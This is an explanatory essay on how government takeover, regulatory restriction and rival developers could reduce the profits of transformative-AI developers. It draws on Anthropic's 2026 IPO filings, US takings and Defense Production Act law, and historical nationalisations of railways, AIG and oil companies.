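# Nationalisation, regulation and rival developers as risks to the profits of transformative AI

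## What a developer stands to earn and three ways to lose it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. No system has yet had an effect of that size, but developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable AI models, are spending very large sums in the hope of building one. Investors fund this work because they expect to own the profits, but they may lose those profits if a government takes over the system, a regulator limits who can use it, or a competitor builds one first.

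### Where the profit would come from

The most familiar way for a developer to earn money is to sell access to a model running in a data centre, charging customers according to how much they use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public for the first time. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, and about 80% of that came from businesses paying by use, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A transformative system could do far more of the work that employers now pay people for, so customers might pay much more for it than they now spend on software.

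A developer can also keep the system for its own use. The system could design drugs or write software to sell, but the use that matters most to developers now is research on the next AI system. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to improve AI, with the company expecting to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" reach "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its own safety policy. A developer profits from this research later, through a better or cheaper model, rather than through a direct sale.

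While a developer has a lead, meaning a period in which no rival can offer the same capability, it can also charge close to what the capability is worth to the customer. Once a rival catches up, each can win customers by undercutting the other, and the price moves towards the cost of running the model. This may already be happening to a small extent at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, and would have risen by about $600 million more without price reductions on new models and contractual discounts. Those reductions and discounts took away roughly a tenth of what the extra usage would have brought in. Nolan suspects competition is the cause, though a developer may also charge less because a new model is cheaper to run.

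### Why so much of the money is at risk

A developer pays for chips, electricity and researchers before it knows what the resulting model will earn. In the first half of 2026, by Kahn's account, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. Most of the second sum is a sunk cost, meaning that the company cannot recover it if somebody stops the project or takes it. A data centre has other uses and a lease can sometimes pass to another tenant, but the money spent on electricity for a training run is gone, and a model that a rival has overtaken may sell for very little.

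The larger exposure lies in what Anthropic has promised to spend. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives the two figures side by side: $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and $895.4 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that falls due within twelve months. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so without further growth the coming year's commitments alone would absorb all of Anthropic's revenue. (Growth has been fast. A year earlier the quarterly figure was $1.4 billion.)

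Some of the $895.4 billion is more firmly committed than the rest, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). About $213.8 billion is under contracts that carry termination rights or depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding its own financing. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, with some exceptions, whether or not it uses the capacity. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that the company expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value. Roughly half of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. A week later Anthropic raised the total slightly, to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

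A developer commits to buying computing capacity years in advance partly because the alternative is expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and attributed the change mainly to two items. One was a non-cash charge of $2 billion for a donation programme. The other, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), was $5 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave another reason for committing early at a conference in December 2025. According to EconoTimes, he said that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will produce. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders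 too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic therefore plans around a pessimistic case, near the tenth percentile of its growth forecasts. At the end of September it also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover only about two years of its commitments.

Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise. Much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Kahn stresses this mismatch.

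Fixed payments like these magnify the effect of lost sales on profit. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100, owes 70 for computing regardless of sales, and has other costs of 10. Its profit is 20, so losing a fifth of its sales would wipe out that profit if its costs stayed the same. The same arithmetic applies to any developer that has bought its capacity in advance, so an event that seems moderate to customers can be severe for the owner.

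### Takeover, restriction and a rival

Takeover can mean nationalisation, in which a government takes ownership of a company or its assets, with or without payment. It can also mean that the company stays in private hands but the government controls it so extensively that the owners no longer decide how the system earns money. The effect on investors is much the same, since they are left with whatever the state chooses to pay or a court makes it pay.

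Under a restriction, the owners keep and run the company, but a rule or order limits when they can release the system, who may buy it, what they may charge, or what customers may use it for. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of possible "disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. Restrictions can range from a delay of a few weeks to a lasting ban on sales abroad, and the developer keeps paying for its data centres in the meantime.

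The third risk is competition from a rival developer, which requires no government action. The rival may reach the capability first, or soon enough afterwards that the lead earns very little. The developer's owners still have their model and are free to sell it to anyone, but not at the price they were counting on.

These three risks overlap. An order that keeps one developer's model off the market restricts that developer and gives its rivals an opening, and a long enough series of restrictions can gradually become a takeover. The risks are still worth separating because the money goes to different places. After a takeover, it goes to the state. When a rival catches up, much of it goes to customers, who pay less. Under a restriction, some of it may go to nobody because the sales never take place.

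### Putting a number on a risk

The usual way to combine how likely an event is with how much damage it does is a probability-weighted value: multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Take a project that is worth 100 to its owners if nothing disturbs it. There is a 20% chance of an event that leaves them with 40. The project is then worth

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88.

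The risk lowers the project's expected value by 12, from 100 to 88, before anything has happened. If building the system costs 90, the project is no longer worth starting. No single project will return exactly 88, which is the average over many such projects. An investor who has only one, and fixed bills to pay, may reasonably care more about the possibility of getting only 40.

The recovery fraction is the share of a company's undisturbed value that owners still hold after a takeover, a restriction or a rival's success. In the example, owners keep 40 of the 100, so the fraction is 0.4. Bond investors use a similar number for what lenders get back when a borrower defaults. The recovery fraction matters as much as the probability of the event, but arguments about nationalisation often leave it out. A 12% chance of losing everything also lowers the value to 88, as does a 60% chance of an event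 that leaves owners with 80. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely but expects the state to pay well can therefore reach the same valuation as someone who thinks it is unlikely and expects no compensation.

Money that arrives later is worth less today, because the owner could have invested it in the meantime and because it may not arrive. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which investors mark down future profits, and the present value of those profits is what they are worth today after the markdown. At a discount rate of 10%, a payment of 110 due in a year has a present value of 100, and a payment of 100 due in ten years has a present value of about 39. The same markdown applies to bills. If Anthropic's $895.4 billion falls due at an even pace within each stretch of the published schedule, its present value at 10% is roughly $520 billion.

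Risk also builds up over time. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 2.2% a year adds up to a 20% chance over ten years, as in the example, and to about 34% over the nineteen years to 2045, when the last of Anthropic's present commitments fall due. The rate need not stay constant, and there are reasons to expect a government's interest in a system to grow as the system becomes more capable. The date of a takeover also matters, because one in the second year costs the owners nearly all the profits, while one in the fifteenth costs them only what is left.

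Even the 100, the undisturbed value, is hard to estimate. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Its third-quarter operating profit, even before share-based pay and the donation charge, comes to about $10 billion a year, so buyers were paying around 150 times that for profits that mostly do not exist yet. Valuations also changed quickly. Eight days earlier, the company had set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion some people had suggested a few weeks before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and the company's value briefly passed $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq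 debut*). These prices already include whatever buyers think about takeovers, restrictions and rivals, so they correspond to the 88 in the example, and nobody observes the 100.

### Why it matters to people who own no shares

Companies build these systems because they expect to profit, so a change in the expected profit changes how much they build and how soon. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer companies' expectations from their spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $381 billion on capital projects in 2025, and mid-2026 forecasts put their 2026 spending at $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter reason that a firm keeps adding capacity until the expected return on the last unit just covers investors' required return plus wear and tear. They find that the $1.09 trillion they project for 2027 makes sense only if productivity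 in the AI sector jumps by a factor of about 2.7.

In the sum that firms maximise in their model, the owners receive everything the AI sector produces beyond what they reinvest. Suppose instead that the firms expect a state or a rival to take part of the gain from the jump. To justify the same spending, the jump would then have to be larger than 2.7. Or, for a jump of a given size, firms would build less. (Spending is evidence of what managers expect, which may be wrong, and managers who are afraid of falling behind may spend more than the profit would justify.)

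A government that makes nationalisation look more likely therefore also affects how much private money goes into transformative AI, perhaps without meaning to. Less money would probably delay the technology, which would be welcome to people who think safety research needs the time but unwelcome to those waiting for a medicine the system might find. Competition may speed up development, because a developer that expects whoever finishes second to earn very little has a reason to hurry, even though rivals lower the average profit.

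## Government takeover: how it could be done and what owners would be paid

How a developer's owners would fare in a government takeover depends on the form of the takeover, the law behind it, and whether the company was thriving or failing at the time. They could do well even if the state took the whole company, provided it paid what the company was worth, but they could also lose nearly all the profit while keeping every share.

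### Ownership, control and "The Project"

A government that fully nationalises an AI developer acquires either the company's shares or only its assets. If it takes the shares, the company's debts and contracts come with them, which for Anthropic include about $900 billion of computing commitments. If it takes only the trained model and the research behind it, the company keeps those obligations but has little left to sell. Its owners would then need a court to award compensation for the model large enough to cover the obligations.

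Under soft nationalisation, owners keep their shares while the government gradually gains control over the company. Officials might begin by stationing an inspector at the company and asking to approve its large customers. Later they might appoint directors, decide which training runs can go ahead, take over distribution of the model, or cap what investors earn.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) points out that the US government already has a good deal of control over weapons makers like Lockheed Martin. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The government is these companies' main customer, issues their staff's security clearances, puts its own employees in their plants, and can move its orders to the front of the queue. Bostrom thinks investors may reasonably worry about de facto expropriation,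 in which a state takes a property or its income for less than its value without formally seizing anything. But Lockheed's shareholders still earn a profit, so owners can tolerate a fair amount of government control.

The shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did much worse. A federal agency took control of these two mortgage companies during the 2008 financial crisis. Private investors kept their shares, but for several years from 2013 nearly all the companies' profits went to the Treasury under its agreement with the agency.

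Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up running the development of AGI, in an effort Aschenbrenner calls "The Project". The cloud companies, the developers and the government might form a joint venture, which the developers would join more or less voluntarily. The Manhattan Project, the usual comparison, was a new government programme and took over no existing company, as TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) notes. An AI version would have to absorb models, data centres and staff that private investors have already paid for.

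Those investors' return would depend on the terms of entry. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium works for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, because its managers did not want to be accused of profiting from the war. A developer on similar terms would recover what it spent under the contract but make no profit, and it might never recover what it had spent before the contract began.

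### Taking a success and rescuing a failure

TBPN Digest describes Tyler Cosgrove's classification of past US takeovers by how much control the government took and whether it acted for national security or in response to economic distress. The reason matters to owners because it usually indicates what their shares were worth before the takeover. A government acting for security may want the most successful company in the industry, whereas in a distress takeover the shares have already lost most of their value.

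The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the leading developers may never be sustainably profitable. They say that a model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, that the best models perform much alike, which holds prices down, and that competitors a few months behind give similar models away. If investors conclude that the companies cannot earn a return, they want the government to turn the companies into public agencies, with research organised like a national laboratory and computing like a water or power utility. They do not want investors to receive a "golden parachute".

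Suppose a developer's shares would be worth 100 if its system succeeded and 5 if it failed. Seizure without payment would cost the owners 100 after a success but only 5 after a failure, because they would already have lost the other 95 to competition or weak demand. An investor who counts the failure and the rescue as two separate total losses is therefore counting most of the money twice. The condition that Schneier and Sanders set is also not close to being met. They wrote in August 2026, when AI shares were falling, but by November investors were eagerly buying Anthropic's shares.

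### Legal routes in the United States

Congress has the strongest legal authority to carry out a takeover. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Kohl v. United States* (1875) that the federal government has the power of eminent domain, which lets it take private property for public use if it pays. Congress could pass a statute that names the companies, sets up a body to run them and provides the money. The money would be hard to find, because Anthropic alone would cost $1.5 trillion at its November offering price, while the whole federal research and development budget is about $200 billion, according to Schneier and Sanders.

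A president who wanted to act without new legislation would probably look first to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse on June 30, 1953, according to Levin's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee, *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*. The Act also does not clearly allow the government to buy shares. Senator Jack Reed noted at a recent Senate hearing that it contains no reference to equity, according to the legal-analysis site Lawfare.

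The government's remaining power is mostly over orders. It can require a company to serve it before other customers, or to accept a contract that the company would rather refuse. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions of the president's choosing. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that agencies routinely use the priority power but have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War.

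The government pays companies for orders it places under the Defense Production Act. In April 2020, the US health department used the Act to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors for $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. The regulations normally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale. A priority order for access to a model would therefore cost the owners only what they lose by making other customers wait, which could be nothing if the developer has spare capacity.

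An allocation order could cost the owners far more. If the government claimed most of a developer's computing capacity on its own terms, the owners would keep their shares, but the company would have little business left. It is unclear whether the Act allows this. Its wording on allocation is very broad, but under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous text.

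In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In Rozenshtein's analysis, the legal case depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. If it wanted Claude as it is, without the contractual limits, both sides would have a reasonable case, though the broad allocation wording might favour the government. A Claude retrained without its safety restrictions would look much more like a new product, and the regulations let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

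No court had to rule on the threat, because by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped it and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead, as Lawfare reported. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat may be enough to change what a company does. Owners may therefore give up a good deal before the government issues a formal order.

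Most of the Act is also due to expire on December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding measure moved the date from September 30, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The president signed that measure in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has renewed the Act dozens of times, so a permanent lapse seems unlikely. A pending bill would extend it to 2031 and allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The new condition might not restrain a president very much, since a president can declare a national emergency alone.

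Emergency powers give a president other options, though these also fall short of ownership. According to The Daily Brief (2026), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions, freeze assets and regulate property in which a foreigner has an interest. Foreign investors hold stakes in several developers, so a president might try to use the law against those developers. The law permits confiscation only of foreign property, and only when the United States is at war or under attack. A freeze could still hurt owners badly, and courts have usually held that the government does not have to compensate them. But the Supreme Court recently struck down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, so an aggressive reading of these powers may not survive a court challenge.

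One peacetime power to seize a business survives in the Selective Service Act of 1948. The president can place compulsory orders for military goods and, if a company refuses, take possession of its plant and run it in return for fair compensation. To use this power against an AI developer, the government would have to persuade a court that a data centre counts as a plant under the Act and that access to a model counts as a military good.

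President Truman acted without a statute when he ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the president had no authority to do it. The Defense Production Act still included a power to requisition property then, but the government conceded that it had not met the Act's conditions. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the Trump administration's recent stakes in companies such as Intel, all of which agreed to the deals.

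*Youngstown* protects owners from a president acting alone, but not from Congress. It might also help a developer less than it helped the steel companies, which got their mills back in working order. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has even brief access to them can keep a copy. A two-month seizure is also a long one for a developer whose competitors are only a few months behind.

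### What the government would have to pay

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts generally interpret this as fair market value, the cash price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. They base compensation on what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained. If an AI system were worth $10 trillion to the government because of the military advantage it gives, but only $2 trillion to private shareholders, the government would owe $2 trillion.

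A model's weights probably count as property, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. xAI recently relied on that idea when it claimed that a California law on disclosing training data took its secrets without payment. According to Lawfare, a federal court refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any actual secret. xAI has appealed.

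For a listed company, a court would probably start from the share price. That price already reflects investors' fear of a taking, which might seem to leave owners short even when the government pays in full. Whether it does depends on what they expect to receive. Suppose a developer would be worth 100 undisturbed and investors see a 20% chance of a taking. If they trust the government to pay the whole market price, *P*, then

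*P* = 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × *P*,

and the only solution is *P* = 100. The threat costs them nothing. If they expect to receive half the market price, the last term becomes 0.2 × 0.5 × *P*, and the price falls to about 89. Owners who then lost the company would get about 44. A government with a reputation for paying can therefore talk about nationalisation without doing much harm to share prices, while one with a poor reputation does harm just by raising the subject.

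However, owners cannot always claim the full market price. In 1942 the government requisitioned a steam tug while its wartime purchases were driving up tug prices. The Court of Claims awarded the owner $15,500, though the government had valued the tug at $9,000. In *United States v. Cors* (1949) the Supreme Court set that award aside, holding that the government did not have to pay for the part of the price that its special demand had created.

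The same rule could reduce what a developer's owners are paid in a crisis. If the developer's share price soared because the military suddenly needed its model, government lawyers would argue for excluding the increase from compensation. The owners would reply that the value came from private customers. Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses, could make that case more easily than a company that sold mainly to the Pentagon.

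All this assumes that a court finds a taking, which is fairly easy to show when the government seizes shares or occupies a data centre. Soft nationalisation is harder to litigate because the government may never take any one thing. It might add an inspector one year and a veto over customers the next. Courts order payment for rules that reduce a business's value without taking it only in extreme cases. Uncompensated control of this sort may be the worst outcome for owners that the law allows, worse than formal nationalisation at the market price.

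### How the government paid for the railways and AIG

The federal government took over the country's railways at the end of December 1917, after wartime traffic had overwhelmed them, and gave them back on March 1, 1920. The companies remained the owners and received rent. Congress capped the rent at each railway's average annual operating income over the three years to June 1917, and a company that thought this too little could go to court. During this period, costs rose much faster than fares and freight rates, and the government lost more than $1 billion. Most owners were probably better off with the rent than they would have been running the railways themselves.

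AIG's shareholders were in a much weaker position. In September 2008 the insurer was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and in return the government received 79.9% of the company. The existing shareholders had no vote on the deal and got no payment for the shares they gave up. One of the largest, Starr International, sued for tens of billions of dollars.

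In *Starr International v. United States* (2015), the trial judge found that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand AIG shares in return for its loan, but awarded Starr nothing. Without the loan, the judge reasoned, AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless, so the shareholders had lost nothing. An appeals court threw out the finding of illegality in 2017, ruling that only AIG could bring that claim, and Starr still received nothing. AIG survived, and its old shareholders kept about a fifth of it. If a developer needs the government to pay its computing bills, its owners should expect a similar outcome, in which they keep a minority stake and receive no compensation for the rest.

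### A company whose profit grows tenfold

A formula based on the previous three years worked well for the railways because their income changed slowly, but it could be disastrous for a developer's owners. A developer might earn profits of $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion in three successive years, before a new system raises profit to $30 billion in the fourth year, where it would stay without interference. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent income of $30 billion a year is worth $300 billion.

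If the government takes the company at the end of the third year and pays the three-year average profit, the owners get 2 a year instead of 30. That income is worth 20, a recovery fraction of about 7%. If the government waits a year, the average covers profits of 2, 3 and 30, and the payment rises to 11.7 a year. The table compares these results with payment at market value. The fourth row is for a case where buyers at the end of the third year think the system has an even chance of working and that profit will stay at 3 if it doesn't.

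| Basis of payment | Date of taking | Value of payment ($ billion) | Share of the 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year average profit | End of year 3 | 20 | 7% |
| Three-year average profit | End of year 4 | 117 | 39% |
| Three-year average profit | End of year 5 | 210 | 70% |
| Market value, even odds of success | End of year 3 | 165 | 55% |
| Market value | End of year 4 | 300 | 100% |
| Market value, less a third due to government demand | End of year 4 | 200 | 67% |

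A price of 165 is fair given what buyers knew at the time, but it is less fair if officials already knew from private tests that the system worked. The government could then take over only the systems that worked, at prices still discounted for the risk of failure.

The railways' owners also got their property back, but this might not help an AI developer's owners much if rivals overtook the company in the meantime. Suppose the government pays 2 a year for two years and then returns the company. If its profit of 30 a year is intact, the owners keep about 84% of the original value of 300. If rivals have overtaken it and it never earns anything again, they keep about 1%.

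A developer might have no past profit to average. Anthropic was losing money again by the third quarter of 2026, so a three-year average would probably give its owners nothing. Its lawyers would surely insist on market value, which the Constitution entitles the owners to. Income formulas are more likely to appear in a negotiated deal, or in a temporary takeover like the railways'.

### Where property has less protection

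An American owner who wins a takings case against the federal government can expect the Treasury to pay, but Russia refused to pay the majority shareholders of Yukos, once its largest oil company, even after they won in arbitration. The Russian tax authorities had presented Yukos with enormous bills for back taxes and auctioned its main production business in 2004. Most of the assets ended up with the state oil company, Rosneft, though Russia never called this nationalisation. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague awarded the shareholders about $50 billion.

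Tribunals add interest to make up for late payment, but the owners must still find Russian assets abroad that a court will let them seize. If a developer is in a country where courts rarely rule against the government, its owners may recover almost none of its value.

Bostrom suggests ways for a company to make expropriation harder, such as putting data centres in several countries and getting governments to pledge not to nationalise it, ideally in laws or treaties, though a later legislature can repeal an ordinary law. Each host country could also seize the data centres on its territory, which Bostrom treats as a possible safeguard against a US government that breaks its word. Shareholders may find that less reassuring, since the host country would have no obvious reason to hand the assets to them.

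### The public argument over nationalisation

Wilkins's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* collects some of the remarks that people who run AI companies made in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current course. The government would now have to buy out the private owners or find a way to avoid doing so, a problem it would not have faced if the project had been public from the beginning.

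Alex Karp, who heads Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, warned that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and refuses to help the military is inviting nationalisation. If he is right, owners also have to worry about how other companies behave, because voters and officials angry at one developer might support a law to nationalise all of them.

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026) that the public cannot leave a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, and one pointed out that France had paid industry huge sums for its nationalisations in the 1980s. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing (in the subtitle, he offers them "$20 and bus fare") and that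 the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies.

Under present US law that plan would probably fail. The Act has had no requisition power since 1953, and *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Ackerman's own newsletter, Forever Wars, mentions *Youngstown* as a limit on presidential power. Even Congress cannot take a valuable company without compensation by ordinary statute, because the Takings Clause would still apply. The main danger to owners is probably that the movement wins support for something a court would not call a taking, such as a very high tax on AI profits.

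Schneier and Sanders make a different case, based on how a public developer would behave. It could be open about its models, train them only on properly licensed data, and avoid the expense of several companies repeating much the same training run. Private investors would get no return from any of this. An agency that sold access near cost would also hold down the prices of developers that stayed private, so a takeover could reduce their profits too.

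Adam Thierer objects to all of it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He applies the word "soft" more widely than most, to public equity stakes and profit-sharing deals as well as control, and argues that every version replaces competition with political decisions. Officials who co-own AI systems would have to choose which companies deserve support. A favoured company might earn more than it would in an open market, while its competitors earn less. Thierer would prefer broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations. Taxes would also reduce owners' profits, but owners would share the cost with the rest of the economy and would still decide how their systems earn money.

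Bostrom also objects that a US national project would exclude about 96% of the world's population from ownership, whereas almost anyone with savings can buy shares in a listed company. If the United States nationalised a developer, foreign shareholders would have the same claim to compensation as American ones, but they cannot vote for the Congress that would write the terms.

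## Bargaining with the state: why success raises the risk and what a public stake buys

A government that could legally take over a developer may still decide it gains more by leaving the company alone. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon explained why governments often start with that view but change their minds once a company has invested, a pattern he called the obsolescing bargain. He had foreign-owned mines and oil fields in mind.

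### How an investor's position weakens

A country may have oil that it cannot extract, while a foreign company has the money and skill and can choose among several countries. The government therefore offers good terms, such as low taxes. The company drills wells and lays pipelines, which it cannot take away, and by then everyone knows that the oil is there. Since the government no longer has to attract the investment, it can raise taxes, ask for shares or take over the oil field. The company will usually keep pumping as long as it covers its running costs.

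Suppose an oil field costs 100 to develop and 20 to run, and produces oil worth 200. Before development, the company won't accept less than 120 of the revenue, so the government can ask for at most 80. Once the company has spent the 100, it is better off staying if it keeps anything over 20. The government can then ask for almost 180, an increase equal to the sunk cost.

A developer that has just trained a model is in a similar position. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost seven times what it spent serving its customers. A government could have demanded several billion dollars more, and Anthropic would still have done better by running its existing models than switching them off. But the company would have had less to spend on research, and a year later the government would have had a weaker company to tax.

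Governments with strong courts also change the terms. Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, taking it from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, as Thomas and Worrall (1990) note in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*. Companies respond by holding back some of their investment. Petrochemical firms built plants in stages, which was less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when officials pressed them. In Canada, Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices had fallen and the government had brought in a new energy programme. The company later went ahead with the project in six stages. One executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

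AI developers get some of this protection without planning it, because a model goes out of date within months and the government needs somebody to make the next one.

### The value of future investment

Thomas and Worrall built a mathematical model of this protection, and published the final version in 1994. Each year a company decides how much to invest in a country. Once the output is ready, the government either accepts the payment that the two sides agreed or confiscates everything. If it confiscates, the company never invests there again. The government cannot run the project itself, so it gets nothing more. In the simplest case, the government keeps to the agreement as long as

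*t* + *αV* ≥ *r*.

Here *r* is this year's output and *t* is the agreed payment to the government this year. *V* is the value, as of next year, of all the payments the government expects from then on. The discount factor *α* is what a payment of 1 due next year is worth today.

For example, a company might spend 50 a year to produce 100, leaving a surplus of 50 to share. If *α* is 0.9, a payment of 10 every year, starting now, is worth 100 to the government, the same as confiscating this year's output. The company can therefore avoid confiscation by paying 10 a year and keep the other 40. A less patient government would require a larger payment. If *α* were 0.5, it would require the whole surplus of 50, and below 0.5 the company could not offer enough and would not invest.

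Thomas and Worrall found that the company can do better than paying a constant amount. It begins by investing too little and paying the government nothing, then increases both over time. The promise of later payments gives the government a reason to wait, which makes larger investments safe. Oil companies seem to behave roughly this way. *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) studied all the major oil companies' assets that started production between 1974 and 1999, and found that investment, production and tax payments came later in countries with weak property rights.

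A developer would find that strategy hard to copy. Starting small and building up slowly means letting a rival get there first.

### When one system is worth more than what follows

In this model, the government's restraint depends on there always being a next year. Thomas and Worrall point out that if there were a final year, the government "would certainly expropriate", and the company would expect this and not invest. A transformative AI system might come close to creating a final year, because it could be worth much more than anything its owners could add later.

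In the same example, suppose output is 1,000 this year instead of 100, and everyone expects it to return to 100 afterwards. The surpluses of later years are worth 450 today, so the two sides have 1,450 to divide. The government could get 1,000 by confiscating, so it must receive at least that much in payments now or later, and the owners can keep at most 450. In an ordinary year there is 550 to divide and the government must receive at least 100, so the owners can again keep at most 450, which means the government gets all of the extra 900.

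The owners can bargain for no more than the value of what they can still contribute. If the government could run the project without them and make a surplus of 30 a year, worth 270 today, the most they could get would fall to 180.

The owners are in danger when a system is extremely valuable but needs little further investment from them. Even with output still at 1,000 a year, they could keep far more than 450 as long as that output depended on their investment, because the government would then lose a great deal by confiscating the system.

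Thomas and Worrall's model leaves out some of the reasons a government like that of the United States might avoid seizing an AI company. Courts would probably make the government pay compensation. A seizure would also frighten investors in other industries, whereas the government in the model can lose investment from only one company. A government might accept both consequences if it believed that the AI system would transform the whole economy or decide a war.

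### What happened to oil companies

Oil provides a test of whether governments are more likely to nationalise an industry when it is more profitable. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) studied nationalisations around the world between 1960 and 2006. They concluded that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

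The figures below come from an earlier version in Russian, *Цены на нефть и риск национализации* (2008), which covers 98 expropriations of foreign-owned companies in 40 countries between 1955 and 2003. These include formal seizures, forced sales, forced contract changes that transferred ownership, and takeovers outside the law, such as workers occupying a plant.

Guriev and colleagues recorded whether at least one expropriation took place in each country and year. They then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of an event. They measured oil prices by the gap between each year's price and the price predicted from the previous year's price and the long-term trend. They also used an index of how tightly a country's laws and other institutions constrain its leader, from 1 (hardly at all) to 7.

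The main estimate implies that the odds of an expropriation were about 3.5 times as high when the price was double the predicted level. Expropriations occurred in about 1.8% of the country-years in the sample, so a price that high would raise the yearly chance to about 6%. Each extra point on the constraints index reduced the odds by about 16%. Comparing each country only with itself at other times gave slightly larger effects, at 3.8 times for the price and 22% for the constraints index. A change of leader roughly doubled the odds.

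The price effect is large, but it rests on only a few big price shocks, most of them in the 1970s. The study covers thousands of country-years, but all countries face the same world price. Something else about that decade, such as politics in the Middle East, may explain part of the result. The evidence on institutions is less robust. In the main comparison across countries, the effect of constraints shrinks and loses statistical significance after controlling for literacy, though it returns after also controlling for income.

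Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied 62 countries from 1945 to 2005 and defined nationalisation as the founding of an oil company with majority state ownership. The estimated yearly chance of nationalisation rises from about 1% at the average oil price to about 4% at a very high price, three standard deviations above the average. It falls from about 3% in a full autocracy to less than 1% in a full democracy, although Mahdavi considers the evidence for political constraints weaker than the evidence for prices.

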